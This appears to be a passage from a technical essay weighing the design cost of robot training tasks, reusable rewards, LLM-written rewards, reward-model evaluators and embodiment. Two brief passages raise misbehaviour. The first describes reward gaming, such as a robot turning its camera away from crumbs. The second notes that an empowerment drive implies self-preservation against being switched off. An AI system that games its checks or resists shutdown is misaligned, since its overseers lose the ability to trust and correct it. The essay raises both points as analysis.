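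Some of these choices can take a lot of work. For example, to get realistic starting positions for a robot that turns objects in its hand, engineers have first trained a separate grasping policy and used it to pick the objects up. The choices also interact. When Park and colleagues improved one kind of choice at a time, they got stuck at combinations they could improve only by changing two or more kinds together. They also tested a program that used GPT-4 to write the shaping code for the four-legged robot. When it designed only the reward, the observations or the actions, it scored between 0.967 and 0.986, about the same as human designers, who scored 0.973. When it designed the reward and observations together, its score fell to 0.196. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result is better evidence that the choices interact than that current models would fail.

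Some of this work is done only once for all the training tasks. In Meta-World, every task uses the same format, with 39 numbers for the observation and four for the action, so the designers chose it once for the arm. Starting states, goals and rules for ending an attempt are more likely to need to be designed for each task.

### Training tasks that the agent generates

The main reply to the objection is that people don't have to write the training rewards. Gupta and colleagues made this reply themselves, with a method they call unsupervised meta-reinforcement learning. The method starts with an environment with no reward function and has three stages.

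1. The agent learns a set of skills, each with a label z. A second network, the discriminator, sees a state w and estimates the probability D(z | w) that skill z produced it. The skills earn reward for being easy to tell apart, so they spread out over different states. This stage uses an existing method called DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need".
2. The method discards the skills and keeps the discriminator. Each label now defines a training task with the reward r_z(w) = log D(z | w).
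3. MAML trains an agent on these tasks, exactly as it would on tasks that people had written.

Suppose the kitchen robot has learned 50 skills, and skill 7 usually ends with the arm at the fridge. In a state that all 50 skills are equally likely to produce, D is 1/50 and the reward for task 7 is log(1/50), or about −3.9. Near the fridge, D approaches 1 and the reward approaches its maximum, zero. The robot therefore gets a "go to the fridge" task without anyone writing one. A task produced this way may not match anything a person would want.

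### The worst-case guarantee

Gupta and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training on self-generated tasks is the best preparation for an unknown task. They start with tasks in which the agent must end an attempt in a particular goal state g, and earns nothing otherwise. The agent explores with a fixed policy until it happens to find the goal, then returns there every time. If that policy ends in state g with probability ρ(g), the agent needs 1/ρ(g) attempts on average. When goals occur with probabilities p(g), the expected number of attempts is

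Σ_g p(g) / ρ(g)

If designers know p, they can minimize this sum by making ρ(g) proportional to the square root of p(g). If they don't, they can minimize the worst case by exploring all the goals equally, which is a minimax strategy. With 100 possible goals, each goal then takes 100 attempts on average. No policy has a better worst case, because every policy gives at least one goal a probability of 1/100 or less, and that goal takes at least 100 attempts on average.

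The agent can learn to explore in this way by meta-training on goals drawn uniformly. To generate such goals, the method maximizes the mutual information between the skill label and the final state, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is highest when each skill reliably leads to one state and the skills together cover all states equally. DIAYN uses a discriminator to approximate this objective in practice.

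The formula also measures how much it helps to know which tasks are common. Suppose 90% of chores end at ten of the 100 places in a kitchen, and the other 10% are spread evenly over the remaining 90. An agent whose designers know this needs 36 attempts on average, compared with 100 for an agent that explores uniformly, but it needs 180 for each of the less common places. If the agent generates its own tasks, designers don't have to describe the task distribution, but the agent lacks that information.

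The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- All the tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards. Gupta and colleagues rely on this to escape the no-free-lunch theorems, which would otherwise rule out a method that works for every task.
- The dynamics are deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result.
- The agent keeps no memory of failed attempts. With one, it could avoid searching the same place twice and find any of the 100 goals within 100 attempts.

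The proof extends to tasks that reward one exact sequence of movements, which can stand in for ordinary reward functions. The guarantee is much weaker for these tasks. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about a million sequences, so even the best policy needs about a million attempts on average. A robot that gets useful rewards along the way could do far better.

### Experiments with self-generated tasks

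Gupta and colleagues tested the method on a point moving in a plane, a two-legged "cheetah" that had to run at set speeds, and a four-legged "ant" that had to walk to set positions. In all three, the agent learned new tasks faster than one that started from scratch. It also beat an agent that had first practised seeking out novel states, so exploration alone did not account for the benefit.

They then compared it with meta-training on human-designed tasks. The designed tasks gave a faster start with the point and the cheetah, but the self-generated ones soon caught up. With the ant, the designed tasks remained better. Designed tasks that didn't match the test tasks often did worse than self-generated ones. Even rewards from a discriminator with random weights helped with the point and the ant, which suggests that much of the prior is knowledge of how the body moves.

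These environments are simple enough for a varied set of movements to cover most of what a tester might ask. Beck and colleagues say a gap remains between these environments and a realistic robot chef. Camera images raise another difficulty, because skills can be easy to tell apart in ways that don't matter. To address this, Jabri, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, group the agent's recorded experience into clusters, turn each cluster into a task, and regenerate the tasks as the agent improves. The agents could transfer what they had learned to visual navigation and robot manipulation tasks with hand-written rewards. The generated tasks are feasible because they come from what the agent has already done, but Jabri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not match the tasks people eventually set.

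*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) drops the assumption that the dynamics stay the same. The agent moves through grid worlds that differ in how objects interact. One policy searches for goals that the agent finds difficult, and the agent trains on those it reaches in 10% to 90% of attempts after some practice. In new worlds, the agent found more than twice as many goals within 20 attempts as an agent that moved at random or one trained with DIAYN. But in two of the three benchmarks, it earned no reward on 60% of the tasks.

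The experimenter wrote no reward for any particular training task, but did choose what counts as a goal. In one version, a goal was the number of objects of each type in the grid. In another, it was the agent's position and the exact layout of the grid. On a test that involved unlocking a door, the agent scored 0.75 after training with object counts and 0.02 after training with exact layouts. In a large empty room, where it only had to reach a location, it scored 0.23 with counts and 0.53 with layouts. This choice takes very few bits to specify, but it affects which tasks the prior helps with.

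### Models that accept a reward after training

More recent work also tries to remove the learning phase for each new task. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent that trains without rewards in a fixed environment and can then immediately produce a nearly optimal policy for any reward function in a broad family.

These models usually represent each state w by a list of learned features, φ(w), and approximate a reward function as a weighted sum of them:

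r(w) ≈ φ(w) · z

The list of weights, z, identifies the task. During training, the model learns a policy for every z and the features each policy will accumulate over time. When someone supplies a new reward, the model only has to find the matching z and run the policy it has already learned.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this with a real humanoid robot. After training in simulation, a single model could make the robot walk at a requested speed, raise its arms, sit or crouch in response to simple reward functions, without retraining. Adding two rewards together produced combined behaviour, such as walking backward with raised arms. With an extra 4 kg attached to its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within five seconds. The team then searched in simulation for a better z, using a reward for keeping one foot raised, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds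 with the same network.

The training still needed a good deal of human input. Li and colleagues used 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long, to steer the training toward humanlike behaviour, and they say that the range of behaviours depends on these recordings. They also added rewards that penalised unsafe movements, and varied the robot's simulated weight and friction so that the policy would work on the real robot. The model's states describe only the robot's own body, so it could not use a reward for opening a drawer, which depends on whether the drawer is open.

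Each new task still needs a reward. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that current methods assume a set of example states labeled with their rewards. If the agent can observe rewards only by acting, it must first explore to find them, and the paper proposes using the model's own policies to explore.

Even with examples, the model may infer the reward incorrectly. The usual method picks the z that minimizes the squared error over all the example states. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) shows that this can select an inferior policy, because a good average fit may be inaccurate where rewards are high. If the drawer is open in only five of 1,000 example states, predicting almost no reward everywhere gives a small average error but doesn't favour opening the drawer. Li and colleagues also saw this stage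 fail occasionally. For one of their rewards, a few random samples of example states led to very poor behaviour.

### The cost formula with training tasks included

The shared cost L can now be split into two parts. Let L₀ be the cost of everything that serves all the training tasks, such as the simulator, the learning algorithm and the choice of observations. Let M be the number of training tasks and h the average cost of designing one, including its reward and other shaping. With an average saving of s on each new chore, the shared design breaks even when

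N > (L₀ + M × h) / s

If a training task takes as much work to design as a new chore, a prior that removes all the work on each new chore saves work overall only once the agent has faced more new chores than training tasks. If the prior removes half the work, the agent must face more than twice as many new chores as training tasks. Meta-World's hardest test has 45 training tasks and five new ones, so by this standard it would take more work than it saved, though its purpose is to compare algorithms.

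The same calculation works for demonstrations. The kitchen model that first trained on 300 tasks in *RoboCasa365* later needed about 350 fewer demonstrations for each of its 50 target chores, a saving of 17,500. Over those 50 chores, the initial training would reduce the total number of demonstrations only if it used fewer than about 58 per training task. At 100 per training task, it would take 86 chores to break even.

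Writing rewards for chores the robot will have to do anyway is not extra work, so M should include only the tasks that designers add for training. The value of s also depends on what we measure. Meta-training mainly reduces the number of attempts the robot needs on each new task. Designers still have to say what they want, but they may not have to spend hours on a dense reward if the prior lets the robot learn from a simple success test.

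Self-generated tasks replace M × h with the time it takes to design one procedure, however many tasks it generates. But they may reduce s, because the prior will suit some chores badly. Suppose a complete dense reward takes ten hours to design, a success test takes one, and the simulator and other shared work take 100. One team designs 45 training tasks at ten hours each, and its prior lets the robot learn every new chore from a success test. Another team spends 20 hours on a procedure that generates tasks, and its prior lets the robot learn only 40% of new chores from a success test. The table gives the total hours.

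| New chores | No prior | Designed training tasks | Self-generated training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 570 | 248 |
| 50 | 500 | 600 | 440 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 650 | 760 |

With these invented figures, the self-generated tasks break even at 34 chores and the designed ones at 62. From 80 chores on, the designed tasks have the lowest total cost, because their larger saving on each chore outweighs their higher upfront cost.

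Designing a prior once therefore still saves work overall if there are enough new chores, or if the training tasks take little work to generate and the resulting prior still helps with the chores people care about. A robot maker could also spread the work over thousands of customers if they want different chores and their kitchens work in much the same way. If they all want the same 50 chores, N is still 50.

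## The case that rewards can be reused too

In the break-even formula, L can also stand for the effort of designing a shared reward. If one reward can serve all 50 chores, then comparing a shared body with a separate reward for each task wrongly assumes that rewards can't be reused, and designers might save just as much effort by working on a shared reward instead.

People have three main ways to avoid writing a reward for each task. An agent can keep a single reward throughout its life, a language model can write a new reward for each task, or one evaluator can score every task from an instruction. People still have to specify something in each case.

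### One standing reward for many environments

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the reward an agent learns from and the measure of how well it has done. The measure is a fitness function F, which gives a number to the agent's whole history, h. The reward function r matters only through its effect on F. Designers therefore look for the reward that leads to the highest average fitness over a distribution of environments:

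r* = arg maxᵣ E[ F(h) ]

The average is over environments drawn from the distribution and over what happens to an agent that learns from r in each one. The search for r* is called the optimal reward problem, and it is the subject of Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011).

In one experiment, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ between environments. The animal gains a point of fitness for each step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty animal can't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave a hungry animal −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, so it penalized thirst even though fitness depends only on hunger. It led to more eating than any reward that depended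 on hunger alone. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some rewards kept the animal free of thirst for much longer but led it to eat too little.

The reward contains what is true in every environment, which is that drinking helps. Each animal learns for itself where the water is.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes another experiment, in which the food was inside two boxes. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps, so the agent couldn't gain any fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 rewards reduced the penalty for being hungry from −0.05 to −0.01 whenever a box was half open, so the agent practised opening the empty boxes and could eat as soon as the food appeared. An agent with the best reward that depended only on eating still had to learn at that point that boxes contain food.

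Specifying one of 54,000 rewards takes only 16 bits, but finding the right one took a lot of computation. Averaging each reward's fitness over 200 sampled environments means simulating 10.8 million lives for every setting of the learning algorithm. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) avoids trying every candidate by calculating how small changes to the reward affect fitness, then adjusting the reward step by step.

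An optimal reward can never do worse than using fitness itself as the reward, as long as the search includes that option. But designers still have to supply the fitness function, F. In these experiments that was easy, because the environments differed only in where things were and the goal was always to eat. A kitchen robot's chores have different goals. Its designers could define fitness as the number of chores done properly, but they would then have to say what "properly" means for each of the 50 chores. A single reward can encourage useful intermediate steps in many tasks, but the designers still have to define each task in the fitness function.

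### Drives in the genome

Animals don't seem to need a new reward for every task. Their genome specifies the body, much of the brain's initial wiring, and drives such as hunger and pain. Some of these drives are very general. Singh and colleagues mention hungry rats that explore unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and monkeys that press a bar to look out of a window.

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome and does not come from clever learning algorithms. Animals are born with highly structured brains, which let them learn very quickly. But a brain's wiring diagram is far too complex to be written out in full in the genome, so the genome has to contain a compressed version. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck.

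The human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 billion bits. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and it takes about 36 bits to specify which of 86 billion neurons a connection leads to. A complete list would need around 600,000 times as many bits as the genome holds. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) treat the problem formally in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* and also put the genome's capacity orders of magnitude below what an arbitrary brain circuit would require.

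In the break-even formula, the genome is a small L that covers body, prior and reward together, and the animal uses it for everything it does. This is evidence against a sharp division between what designers can reuse across tasks and what they must write for each one. It doesn't show which of the three components saves the most, because evolution shaped them all at once. Evolution also needed an enormous number of trials, which a count of bits leaves out.

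These drives also don't specify the tasks that people want done. A dog's appetite for treats is a built-in reward that makes it easier to teach the dog to fetch slippers, but the trainer must still specify that task by deciding when to give a treat.

A standing reward is also limited to what a built-in detector can pick up. In an example from the essay *Reward Function Design*, a genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for having reason to believe that one is nearby. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, the animal would soon learn to close its eyes. *Reward Function Design* hypothesizes that human brains avoid this by having a learned predictor upstream of the reward, so that thinking about the spider also triggers the reward signal. Similarly, a kitchen robot penalized for visible crumbs may learn to point its camera away from the counter.

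### A body that can fail

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose that a body could supply the goals itself. They start from two facts about living things. An animal's senses, muscles and brain are part of the world, so the world can damage them. An animal also has to keep acting to stay alive, and death is irreversible. Simulated agents usually face neither condition, since the simulator resets them after a failure.

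An agent under these conditions needs a homeostatic drive, meaning a drive to keep itself within the limits in which it can go on functioning. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that the best long-term way to do so is to maximize empowerment, the agent's ability to influence which future states come about. One standard definition is

empowerment = max I(a ; w′)

where I is the mutual information between the agent's actions a and the later state w′, and the maximum is over ways of choosing actions. If a robot has eight possible actions and each reliably leads to a different state, its empowerment is three bits. If its battery is flat, every action leads to the same state and its empowerment is zero.

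They then argue that this one objective requires an agent to model what causes what, since it must keep many options open in a changing world. Such a model is useful for many tasks. They also argue that because other agents can widen or narrow an agent's options, it may benefit from protecting theirs, which could develop into something like care.

The second step depends on how much the agent needs others. A robot has less reason to keep its owner able to repair it if it can get repairs elsewhere. The objective also includes self-preservation, which designers may not want in a robot that people need to switch off. Christov-Moore and colleagues outline a reinforcement learning framework for investigating these ideas, but so far the saving is argued for, not measured. Even if the proposal is right, a robot with this drive alone would keep its battery charged but have no reason to prefer a clean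 counter to a dirty one, unless the owner's reaction affected its future options. Someone would still have to ask the robot to wipe the counter and be able to tell whether it had.

### Language models that write the reward

Designers can also keep a separate reward for each task and have a language model write it. Eureka, a 2023 system, fully automates this. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several candidate reward functions. The system trains an agent on each, keeps the best candidate, and gives the model statistics on how each part of the reward changed during training. The model uses these statistics to write the next batch. In its original configuration, Eureka runs five rounds of 16 candidates, so it trains 80 agents to find one reward. On standard robot tasks, its rewards matched or beat those written by experts.

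Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Eureka sees only numbers. If a humanoid robot throws a package to its destination when it was supposed to push it there, the numbers look fine. Their Reward Design Agent (RDA) adds a vision-language model, which can interpret video as well as text. In each round, RDA does the following:

1. It divides the instruction into subtasks, such as "place both hands on the rear face of the box", and writes candidate rewards with a term for each subtask.
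2. It trains a policy on each candidate and records videos of the result.
3. The vision-language model gives each subtask a score from 0 to 1 and describes what went wrong.
4. RDA keeps the candidate with the highest average score, then revises the subtasks and the reward code.

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. They measured success with each benchmark's own test. They also measured alignment, which is how well the behaviour followed the instruction, by having another model, GPT-4.1, rate videos on a five-point scale and converting the ratings to a range from 0 to 1.

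| Who wrote the reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Both systems beat the dense rewards that people had written for the benchmarks. The tabletop robots succeeded 17% of the time when the success test was their only reward.

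On the package task, RDA soon produced a reward that led to complete success, but the robot was leaning on the box with its torso and its alignment was only 0.30. After the vision-language model identified the weak hand contact, RDA rewrote the reward to count forward movement of the box only while both hands touched it. Over several rounds, alignment rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

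On two of the tasks, Lee and colleagues also added RDA's components to Eureka one at a time. Watching the videos made by far the biggest difference, raising average alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. The same model wrote the rewards in both cases, so most of the improvement came from better checking.

But GPT-5 judged the videos during the search and GPT-4.1 judged the final policies, with no human ratings, so a mistake both models tend to miss would not lower the alignment score. RDA also uses a lot of computation, because every candidate needs its own training run. On the same two tasks, average success fell from 1.0 to 0.20 when RDA wrote one candidate per round instead of eight.

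Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, try to make the search less wasteful by reusing parts of rewards. Eureka rewrites the whole function in each round and can lose a part that worked. MLREF keeps a pool of modules, each a short piece of code for one aspect of the task, and builds the reward as a weighted sum:

R(w, a) = c₁ m₁(w, a) + … + c_K m_K(w, a)

The weights c depend partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely each module's output tracked the agent's performance during training. In each round, the model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules. If no new version comes close to the best result so far, MLREF returns to the previous pool.

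MLREF used about as many training runs as Eureka (81 against 80), and its average was 25.2% above the next best method's on seven locomotion and control tasks and 6.6% above on ten manipulation tasks. But it came first on only two of the ten manipulation tasks, and on a task with a robotic hand it scored 11.75 against Eureka's 17.11. The choice of language model mattered more than the pool. On three test tasks, MLREF kept 73% of its performance without the pool, but only 41% when the older GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reward writing will therefore probably keep improving as language models improve.

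MLREF starts with an empty pool for every task, so it reuses modules between rounds but not between tasks. A module that rewards the gripper for approaching a handle would be useful for drawers, cabinets and the fridge, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether a pool from one task helps with the next. Each task also needs its own fitness function to identify the best reward.

In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) avoid writing reward code for a task's intermediate steps. A language model divides each task into subgoals, and a vision-language model estimates progress toward them. The vision-language model is too slow to run at every step, so they use it for only the first 200,000 of 50 million training steps, to give the agent an initial estimate of how promising each situation is. After that, the agent gets a small reward for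 acting with confidence and a larger one for completing the task, without which it might become confident in the wrong behaviour. The method improved success rates by up to 56 percentage points over the pretrained policy, and by up to 5 points over earlier reinforcement learning methods on familiar tasks.

In all these systems, people no longer write the intermediate rewards themselves, but they still supply an instruction, a simulator whose state the reward code can read and, except in RDA's search, a test of success for each task.

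### One evaluator for every task

A reusable reward model could replace the success test as well. It takes a video and an instruction and returns a score, so a new chore needs only a new instruction. In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues surveyed 114 such methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They found that, depending on the model, the score indicates whether the task is done, how far along it is, how two attempts compare, how much time or reward is predicted to remain, or several of these combined.

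Building a shared evaluator can take a lot of work. The dataset behind Robometer, one of the best-known evaluators, contains more than a million robot recordings from 21 platforms. General-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol can do the same job with only a prompt, so using them adds almost no work for a robot's designers. Many of the specialized evaluators are also adapted from pretrained vision-language models, so a reusable reward often depends on a prior, even if it is not the robot's own.

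Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of five types of real robot attempting 52 tasks, with up to three cameras per attempt. The videos come from a platform that runs learned policies, so the failures occurred naturally. The failures matter because evaluators learn mostly from successful demonstrations, in which progress, movement and elapsed time increase together. A common measure of reward models checks whether later frames in successful attempts score higher, and a score based only on elapsed time gets a perfect 1.000 on it.

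To separate these cues, Liang and colleagues wrote down what earns credit in each task and when the robot should lose it again. Annotators then went through the attempts frame by frame and marked each completion, failure and loss. A program turned the marks into a score over time. They also labelled whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task, and assembled four sets of difficult cases:

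- The robot makes the right movements without the right effect, such as pressing a switch that does not flip.
- It handles an object well but breaks a constraint, for example by putting it in the wrong place.
- It achieves something and then loses it, as when it knocks over a shelf it has just filled.
- The camera does not show the decisive part of the scene.

### Ranking finished attempts

The best evaluators were good at comparing whole attempts. For the 28 tasks in which some attempts got further than others, Liang and colleagues checked how often an evaluator gave its highest final score to the attempt that had got furthest. This happened 85% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for Flora-Rewarder, a specialized evaluator, compared with 44% for a random choice. TOPReward, another specialized evaluator, did worse than chance at 38%.

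They also ranked all the attempts by final score and kept the top tenth. With Robometer, every attempt in the top tenth was fully complete. Someone collecting training data for a robot could therefore use Robometer to discard failures without watching the videos.

The table compares four evaluators and chance, with all figures in percentages. "False credit" is the share of failed attempts, from the sets with missing effects and broken constraints, that scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. For moments when the robot lost progress, the last two columns give the share that each evaluator detected and the share of its detections that were correct.

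| Evaluator | Complete attempts in top tenth | False credit | Losses noticed | Reported losses that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87 | 6 | 24 | 74 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 90 | 3 | 47 | 17 |
| Robometer | 100 | 9 | 26 | 18 |
| VLAC-8B | 40 | 72 | 29 | 12 |
| Chance | 47 | – | – | 10 |

The choice of evaluator matters, since VLAC-8B treated most of these failures as successes. Using a larger model does not reliably fix this. In one series of specialized evaluators, the larger version scored about the same as the smaller one.

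To work for many tasks, an evaluator also has to take the instruction into account. Liang and colleagues tested this by having evaluators score the same moment of a video under the full instruction and under a narrower one, such as one that covers a single object. When the narrower task was complete and the full one was not, general-purpose models that saw the whole video usually gave the narrower task a higher score, as they should. Several specialized evaluators did so less than half the time. If a kitchen robot had packed one of two lunches, such an evaluator might give the same score for "pack one lunch" and "pack two".

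### Lost progress, broken constraints and hidden views

No evaluator reliably detected when a robot lost progress. Liang and colleagues compared scores one second apart in the 17,381 cases where the true state of the task had changed. The state had worsened in 1,702 of them, so a program that always answers "better" would be right 90% of the time. None of the 27 evaluators was that accurate. But that program would never detect a failure, so the last two columns of the table are more informative than overall accuracy.

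The median specialized evaluator falsely reported a loss in a quarter of the cases where the robot was making progress. General-purpose models given the whole video in order rarely reported losses. When given only two neighbouring frames, they detected more of the losses but also raised more false alarms. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of losses it detected rose from 24% to 36%, while the share of its reports that were correct fell from 74% to 33%.

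Wrong placements were especially hard to recognize. General-purpose models reported losses much more often after a drop, which looks like a setback, than they did overall. But an object in the wrong place looks like progress to anyone who doesn't check the instruction, and the models reported a loss after at most 6% of such placements when given the whole video and at most 35% when given two frames. Some specialized evaluators did better, but none detected more than half.

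Evaluators were better at detecting when the robot lost progress it had already made. Robometer detected 55% of these losses and one of the Robo-Dopamine models detected 68%. These percentages are based on only 66 losses from seven attempts, so they could easily change with more data.

None of the evaluators could report that the camera was not showing what mattered. On 22 videos with no view of the task at all, six of the seven general-purpose models chose "better" in 55% to 99% of the comparisons between two frames. This is partly because the test required them to answer "better" or "worse" and to guess if unsure. When they scored the whole sequence and could leave a score unchanged, they mostly did. The models may therefore be able to recognize a missing view if they have an option to report it, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

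Extra cameras help some evaluators. With three synchronized views, GPT-6.1 Sol's combined score for noticing losses and avoiding false alarms rose from 0.35 to 0.51 on a 0-to-1 scale. A kitchen could have more cameras, but designers would then have to count them among the sensors.

How much these errors matter depends on how the evaluator is used. An evaluator that chooses the best of several finished attempts only has to rank them correctly, while one that stops a robot when it is going wrong has to detect the problem in time. Liang and colleagues expect training a policy on the scores to be the most demanding use, because training pushes the policy toward any behavior the evaluator scores too highly.

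### Writing is cheap, checking is not

Suppose a person needs eight hours to write and tune a dense reward for a chore, and two more to watch the robot and confirm that it does what was intended. For 50 chores that comes to 500 hours. If a language model takes over the writing, 100 hours of checking remain. In general, if checking takes v hours per chore, the total for N chores cannot fall below

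N × v

however little the reward itself costs. The same limit applies to a shared body or prior, since someone has to check the robot's behaviour whatever produced it. So checking does not favour one kind of reuse over another, but it limits how much any of them can save. RDA and reusable reward models are attempts to reduce v by having a model do the watching. They save work only if people can trust the model on chores they haven't checked themselves.

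At present, people establish that trust task by task. Liang and colleagues had to define what earns credit in each of their benchmark's 52 tasks and review every attempt. Other researchers can now use the same labels, and a toolbox called RRM-Hub runs the tests on new evaluators, so this work already serves many users. The test results are weaker evidence of how well an evaluator will judge a chore outside the benchmark.

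The number of checks needed also depends on whether results from one task apply to another. Flora-Rewarder's 3% false credit rate comes from one mistake in 34 failed attempts. If these attempts were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, someone would have to check about 300 failed attempts without finding a mistake. Doing this separately for 50 chores would take 15,000 checks. If all the chores could share one sample, 300 checks would be enough, or six per chore.

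However, a shared sample gives only an average. An evaluator that accepted every failed attempt at packing lunches and made no other mistakes would be useless for that chore, but its average error over 50 equally common chores would be only 2%. The results on wrong placements illustrate this risk, because a model could have passed a test made up of dropped objects and still missed most wrong placements.

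To show that the work of checking an evaluator can be spread across tasks, researchers could have people check it on one set of tasks, then use the results to predict its errors on a second set before anyone labels that set. The predictions would have to cover false credit, missed losses and hidden views, and be accurate for each task as well as on average. They would also have to remain accurate after a policy had trained on the evaluator's scores. If the number of human checks needed per new task then kept falling as the first set grew, v would behave like Baxter's a + b/n. The reduction in checking would be large only if a, the part that remains for each task, were small.

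## Does one body make many tasks easier?

A shared body can lower the total design work only if it makes many different chores easier. A hook shaped for one drawer handle saves work on that drawer and little else. Researchers have measured what bodies contribute by how large a controller the robot needs, how much it must sense before each decision and how fast it learns. These are all savings on the policy, and they do not by themselves show that rewards take less work to design.

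### How small a controller can be

A passive dynamic walker is a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a slope without control, because gravity swings the legs forward. Most robots need some control, but their bodies can reduce how much they need. Montúfar and colleagues' theory of cheap control shows how small a controller can be while still producing every behaviour the body allows.

If a robot has |S| possible sensor readings and |A| possible actions, its policy consists of |S| × (|A| − 1) independent probabilities. For each reading, the policy gives every action a probability, and the last one follows because they add up to 1. But many different policies can produce the same behaviour. The embodied behaviour dimension, d, is the number of independent quantities it takes to describe all the behaviours the robot can produce with its body, sensors and surroundings. It has an upper limit:

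d ≤ rank(β) × rank(α)

Here β is the sensor channel and α is the world channel. Roughly, rank(β) is the number of independent distinctions the sensors make, and rank(α) is the number of independent ways the choice of action affects what happens next.

Suppose a robot pulling a drawer on rails has 100 possible readings and eight motor commands. Its policy consists of 700 numbers. If four of the commands pull the drawer and the other four don't move it, then for each reading only the total probability of pulling matters, so d is at most 100.

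Montúfar and colleagues prove that a controller can produce every possible behaviour if it can represent all policies with at most |S| + d nonzero probabilities. Such a policy has one action for each reading and up to d extra ones where it chooses at random. They apply this to the conditional restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network with a layer of hidden units between its inputs and outputs. A network of this kind is large enough if its number of hidden units is at least

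|S| + d − 1

If the robot only has to perform certain behaviours, |S| can be limited to the readings that occur during them.

Montúfar and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated six-legged robot with two joints per leg. Each of its 12 sensors and 12 actuators had 16 levels, so the sensors could give about 281 trillion different readings. By their general lower limit, a network that could represent every policy for this robot would need at least 8 × 10²⁶ hidden units. But the robot only had to walk with one gait, so they recorded that gait, left out the rarest fifth of the data and counted 63 different readings. They estimated d at 3, so 63 + 3 − 1 = 65 hidden units should be enough. For each size from 1 to 100 hidden units, they trained 100 networks to imitate the gait. The original gait covered 20.6 metres in 30 seconds, and the best networks came close to this distance once they had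 about 65 hidden units.

Almost all of the 65 comes from the 63 readings, so the network can be small mainly because the robot has only one behaviour. Other behaviours would add their own readings. If a robot had 50 behaviours, each with 63 readings and none shared, |S| would be 3,150. In this theory, a body helps across many tasks if it leads the robot through the same few readings in all of them or makes many actions equivalent.

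The formula also applies to one type of network and does not give the shortest possible description of the gait. Montúfar and colleagues produced the original gait by driving the joints with sine waves, which take only a few numbers to specify, whereas a network with 65 hidden units has 6,353 adjustable parameters.

### Actions that have the same effect everywhere

Another way to assess a body's contribution is to measure how much information about its situation the agent needs each time it acts. *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden* (Polani, 2011) calls this relevant information and defines it as the smallest mutual information between state and action, I(w; a), among policies that do equally well. An agent with four actions never needs more than two bits per decision, and it needs none if the same action is always right.

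Polani's agent moves north, east, south or west on a grid of 11 by 11 squares, and loses one point for each step until it reaches a goal. In one version, Polani randomly relabelled the four actions in every square before the agent learned anything. The command "north" might move the agent east in one square and south in the next. The agent could still make the same moves, so its best routes did not change. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal, first for the best policy and then for a "blind" agent that knows nothing about where it is.

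| Goal | Steps, best policy | Bits per decision, best policy | Steps, blind agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 10.1 | 0.166 | 14.5 |
| Centre | 5.5 | 1.17 | 205 |
| Corner, actions relabelled | 10.1 | more than 1.1 | more than 222 |

With ordinary labels, a blind agent can reach the corner by choosing at random between north and east, because the walls guide it there. Relabelling removes this help. An agent with the best policy still looks the same to an observer, but it now needs more than six times as much information per decision.

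Relabelling does not change the set of possible behaviours, so the embodied behaviour dimension, d, stays the same as long as the agent can sense which square it is on. How much a body contributes therefore depends on the theory used to measure it.

Relevant information measures only what the agent takes in while acting, but we can also estimate what designers must supply in advance for the same grid. With ordinary labels, a short rule such as "go north to the wall, then east" specifies a policy for reaching the corner. With random labels, the policy must list a suitable label for every square. In the 20 squares that share a row or column with the goal, only one of the four labels is right, so each square takes two bits to specify. In the other 100 squares, two labels are right, so each takes one bit. The list therefore needs about 140 bits for nearly all relabellings, wherever the goal is.

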